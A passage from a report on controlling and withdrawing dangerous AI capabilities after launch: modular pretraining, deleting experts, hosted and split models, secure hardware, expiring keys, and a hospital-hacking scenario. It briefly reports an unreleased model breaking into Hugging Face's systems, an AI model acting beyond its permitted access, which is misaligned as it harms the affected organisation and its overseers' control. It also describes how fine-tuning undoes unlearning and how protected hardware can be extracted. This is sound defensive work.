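Selective masking withstood retraining seven times as long as RMU and matched the stricter filter, while keeping more knowledge of related subjects such as medicine and chemistry. It made the model learn general knowledge about 5 to 6% less efficiently. This slight weakness may account for part of its resistance, because its advantage over the milder filter faded late in retraining when Shilov and colleagues compared models of equal general ability.

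A separate test used English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, left unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several skills at once in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their models have separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The operator can switch each module on or off, so one training run gives 16 possible versions, whereas data filtering would need a separate run for each. A provider could give a vaccine laboratory the virology module and withhold it from everyone else, which avoids one of the main drawbacks of filtering.

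Roland and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, and their method's results were close to those of filtering at every size. They measured a model's remaining knowledge by finding the point in training at which an ordinary model predicted text on the subject equally well. With half of the labels missing, that point was 60% of the way through training for their method and 85% for filtering. Even 60% is high, probably because much of predicting a virology paper is just predicting English. Their retraining test used only about 500,000 tokens. They also don't know what happens to the separation when a developer trains the model further as an assistant, as developers do with almost every commercial model.

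These methods require a developer to train a model from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead start with a mixture-of-experts model that is already trained. They add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts whose use increases most when the model reads hazardous text instead of general text. They train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. Only the new experts learn from that text, while the old ones train on general text without using the new ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies RMU to the remaining model. The table gives Qwen3.5's scores on WMDP's biology questions. The retained shares count only the part of a score above the 25% expected from guessing.

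| Version of the model | Biology score | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 1 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9% | 0.65 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 0.13 |
| The same, after ordinary fine-tuning | 63.0% | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts present, then deleted | 42.8% | 0.31 |
| RMU alone, after ordinary fine-tuning | 78.3% | 0.92 |

Deletion alone removed only about a third of the knowledge. RMU, an unlearning method, hid most of the rest, but ordinary fine-tuning brought the score back almost exactly to where deletion had left it. The results were similar for Intern-S2, while in Gemma 4 part of RMU's benefit remained after fine-tuning. Deletion therefore seems to last better than unlearning.

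Jin and colleagues emphasise the 42.8% figure, which applies if the developer finishes all fine-tuning before deleting the experts. If outsiders fine-tune the published file, the 63.0% figure is more relevant. Even 63.0% may be too low an estimate for a deliberate attack, because the fine-tuning data excluded the life sciences. The deletion and RMU together also lowered the general knowledge score from 82.4% to 77.2%, with most of the loss in biology and health.

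A user can still put the missing facts in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have this weakness, as filtering does. Deleting a module also doesn't affect answers that customers saved while it was switched on.

### Keeping an essential part with the provider

Hosting the whole model gives the provider the most direct control, and it is the only design in this group with a long record of real withdrawals, though customers keep the outputs they have saved. This control weakens if a partner also holds the weights, so O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to handle such partnerships carefully. Customers give up privacy and independence, since the provider processes all their prompts and a single government order can cut everyone off.

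A split model runs some of its layers on the customer's machine and the rest on the provider's. Engineers have built such systems, mainly to save computing power or keep raw data on the customer's device. When the provider disconnects its part, the customer's part can't produce answers. But each new token needs a round trip across the network, so at 40 milliseconds per round trip, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes an extra 40 seconds. The numbers that cross the network can also reveal the customer's text, so the gain in privacy may be small.

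Splitting a model between provider and customer makes it easier for the customer to build a replacement than full hosting does. A customer who holds 40 of a model's 48 layers might need to train only the missing eight, using saved answers as examples. Nobody seems to have measured how much of a leading model's capability could be rebuilt this way, so a provider should be cautious about relying on a split.

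Secure hardware would let the customer hold all the weights in encrypted form. The processor has a protected area that the machine's owner can't normally read. The processor sends the provider a signed report of the software it is running, and the provider replies with a key that works only inside that area. The provider withdraws the model by no longer issuing keys.

Cloud companies already rent out machines with protected areas, mostly to customers who want to hide their data from the cloud company. Controlling a model this way is harder because the attacker may own the machine and can open its case. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected processors, in some cases by tapping the connection to the memory chips. A single successful extraction of the model would turn it into an ordinary file that people could copy, as they copied LLaMA.

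The keys can be set to expire, but if their lifetimes are short, a failure of the key server can cut customers off by accident. If customers replace a 24-hour key only when it runs out, a deliberate withdrawal takes 12 hours on average, and a six-hour server failure would cut off about a quarter of them. If they replace each key after 12 hours, they can keep access through that failure, but a deliberate withdrawal then takes between 12 and 24 hours.

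A licensed chip would need new signed permission from its maker or a government to keep running at full speed. Some processors already have features that a paid licence unlocks, so the basic mechanism exists, but using it to end a dangerous AI capability is still a proposal. Withholding permission would take away the means of running a model but not its weights. Older chips would keep working, and small models run on laptops, so the measure could affect only models that need large numbers of new chips.

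The objection about power is stronger here than for hosting. Whoever issues the licences could stop any work on those chips, including a hospital's, and a thief with the signing key could undo the whole system. An order like the one in June 2026 could also reach models on customers' own machines. The cloud company already has much of this control over rented machines. O'Brien and colleagues point out that firms supplying computing power may have special leverage over monitoring and shutdown.

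### Running a service that can end access

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien et al., 2023) is still a useful guide to carrying out a withdrawal. Besides blocking users and shutting down a model, it lists limits on use, restrictions on features and bans on particular applications. A developer can reduce the amount of text a model handles at once, cut off its access to tools or stop it from setting its own subgoals. These smaller measures matter because a developer may hesitate to shut down a model that many businesses need. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either.

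Expiring credentials end access that people have forgotten to revoke. A contractor's permanent access key may still work years after the contract ends, while a key that lasts a week stops working by itself. For an agent that can make payments, a one-hour key may be better. The provider still needs a way to cancel a key early, since an automated attack can do a lot in an hour.

Limits on volume restrict what people can collect before anyone notices a problem:

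answers collected = accounts × daily limit × days

An account limited to 500 answers a day can collect 15,000 in a month. A reseller with 20,000 such accounts could collect 300 million, so a per-account limit does little unless the provider also checks who controls the accounts.

Staged release starts with a small group of users and expands it if no serious problem appears. Suppose one user in 10,000 would happen to discover a dangerous skill and report it. The chance that a trial with n users reveals it is

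1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

or about 10% with 1,000 users and 86% with 20,000. A small trial can miss a rare problem, while a large one gives more people time to save answers. A developer can improve these odds by inviting testers who know where to look.

Contracts can also require customers to delete saved outputs after a set time. If the insurer deleted them after 90 days, it would have about three months of answers on which to train its small model. But insurers may have to keep such records, and the provider can't easily check that a customer has deleted anything, so the rule mainly reduces copying by customers who intend to obey it. The provider also needs its own records. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) argues that corrections after launch depend on continuous logging and on thresholds for action the developer has set beforehand.

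O'Brien and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who can order a withdrawal, and training staff to carry it out. Software should act alone where people would be too slow, for example to block a dangerous output. For other decisions, they suggest considering a rule like Toyota's, which lets any production-line worker stop the line. Contracts should permit the developer to restrict access, and customers whose work affects safety should have a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A developer could rehearse by switching a model off for an hour when usage is low, to learn how long old access keys keep working and which fallbacks fail.

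Published safety frameworks now cover some of this. METR counted twelve developers with such a policy in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. This rule is firm about launching a model but less clear about what is required if someone discovers the capability after launch. The section on critical safety incidents in the company's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* covers detection, investigation, response and external reporting.

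These commitments keep changing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section called "Restrict Deployment and Further Scaling", while the main sections of the July 2026 version cover recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. Different headings don't prove that Anthropic would act differently, but a customer planning for a shutdown would benefit more from a stated maximum time to end access and a named fallback.

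### A dangerous skill found a month after launch

Suppose a developer launches a model on 1 March. On 31 March, an outside researcher shows that the model can break into a common type of hospital network equipment, an ability the developer's own tests had missed. The table compares the developer's options if it hosts the model with its options if it has published the weights.

| After the report | Hosted access | Open release |
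|---|---|---|
| First hour | Confirm the finding, block similar requests and disable the model's tools | Confirm the finding and close the download page |
| First day | Move most customers to the previous model; warn the authorities, other developers and the equipment's maker | Ask other sites to delete copies and cloud companies to stop running the model; give the same warnings |
| First week | Search the logs for anyone who used the skill | Search for derived models and contact their makers |
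| Later | Remove the skill, test the result and restore access in stages | Publish a corrected version and help hospitals protect their equipment |

O'Brien and colleagues propose a similar first-day response to a model that helps someone design a pathogen. Only approved customers with safety-critical work keep access, and the rest go back to an older model. In another of their scenarios, the company cuts off approved customers too, because attackers could take over their accounts. That danger is serious here because the capability involved is hacking. The developer should approve very few customers, check their security and keep blocking similar requests from them too.

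The log search will work only if the developer has kept a full month of records. Suppose the search finds 12 accounts that used the model against this equipment and collected 3,000 answers in total. The developer can close the accounts, but 3,000 good answers may be enough to train another model in a narrow skill. The developer should therefore tell the equipment's maker that the skill may already have spread.

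If the model has a separate cybersecurity module, the developer can switch it off in minutes and leave the rest of the service running. The developer would still have to test whether this removes the skill it wants to remove, because nobody knew about that skill when they labelled the training data. If the model has no such module, the developer can use unlearning and apply the same change to customers' fine-tuned versions.

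Even a complete withdrawal gives the hospitals limited time. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones by six or seven months in cyber capabilities. If this model was among the leaders when it came out a month ago, an open-weight substitute could appear in about five or six months. The hospitals should aim to fix their equipment well before then, and sooner if someone has trained a copy.

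After an open release, the skill is already out of the developer's control. If people have downloaded the weights 200,000 times and delete 99.9% of those copies, 200 remain. Cloud companies can stop running the model for people who lack the hardware, which may prevent some casual misuse. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Everyone with a copy would learn what to try from a detailed public warning, so the developer might first warn the equipment's maker and the hospitals privately, but it can't assume that attackers will take long to find the skill themselves.

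The developer could have avoided most of this by offering only hosted access for the first three months. The researcher's report would then have arrived two months before the weights were due for release.
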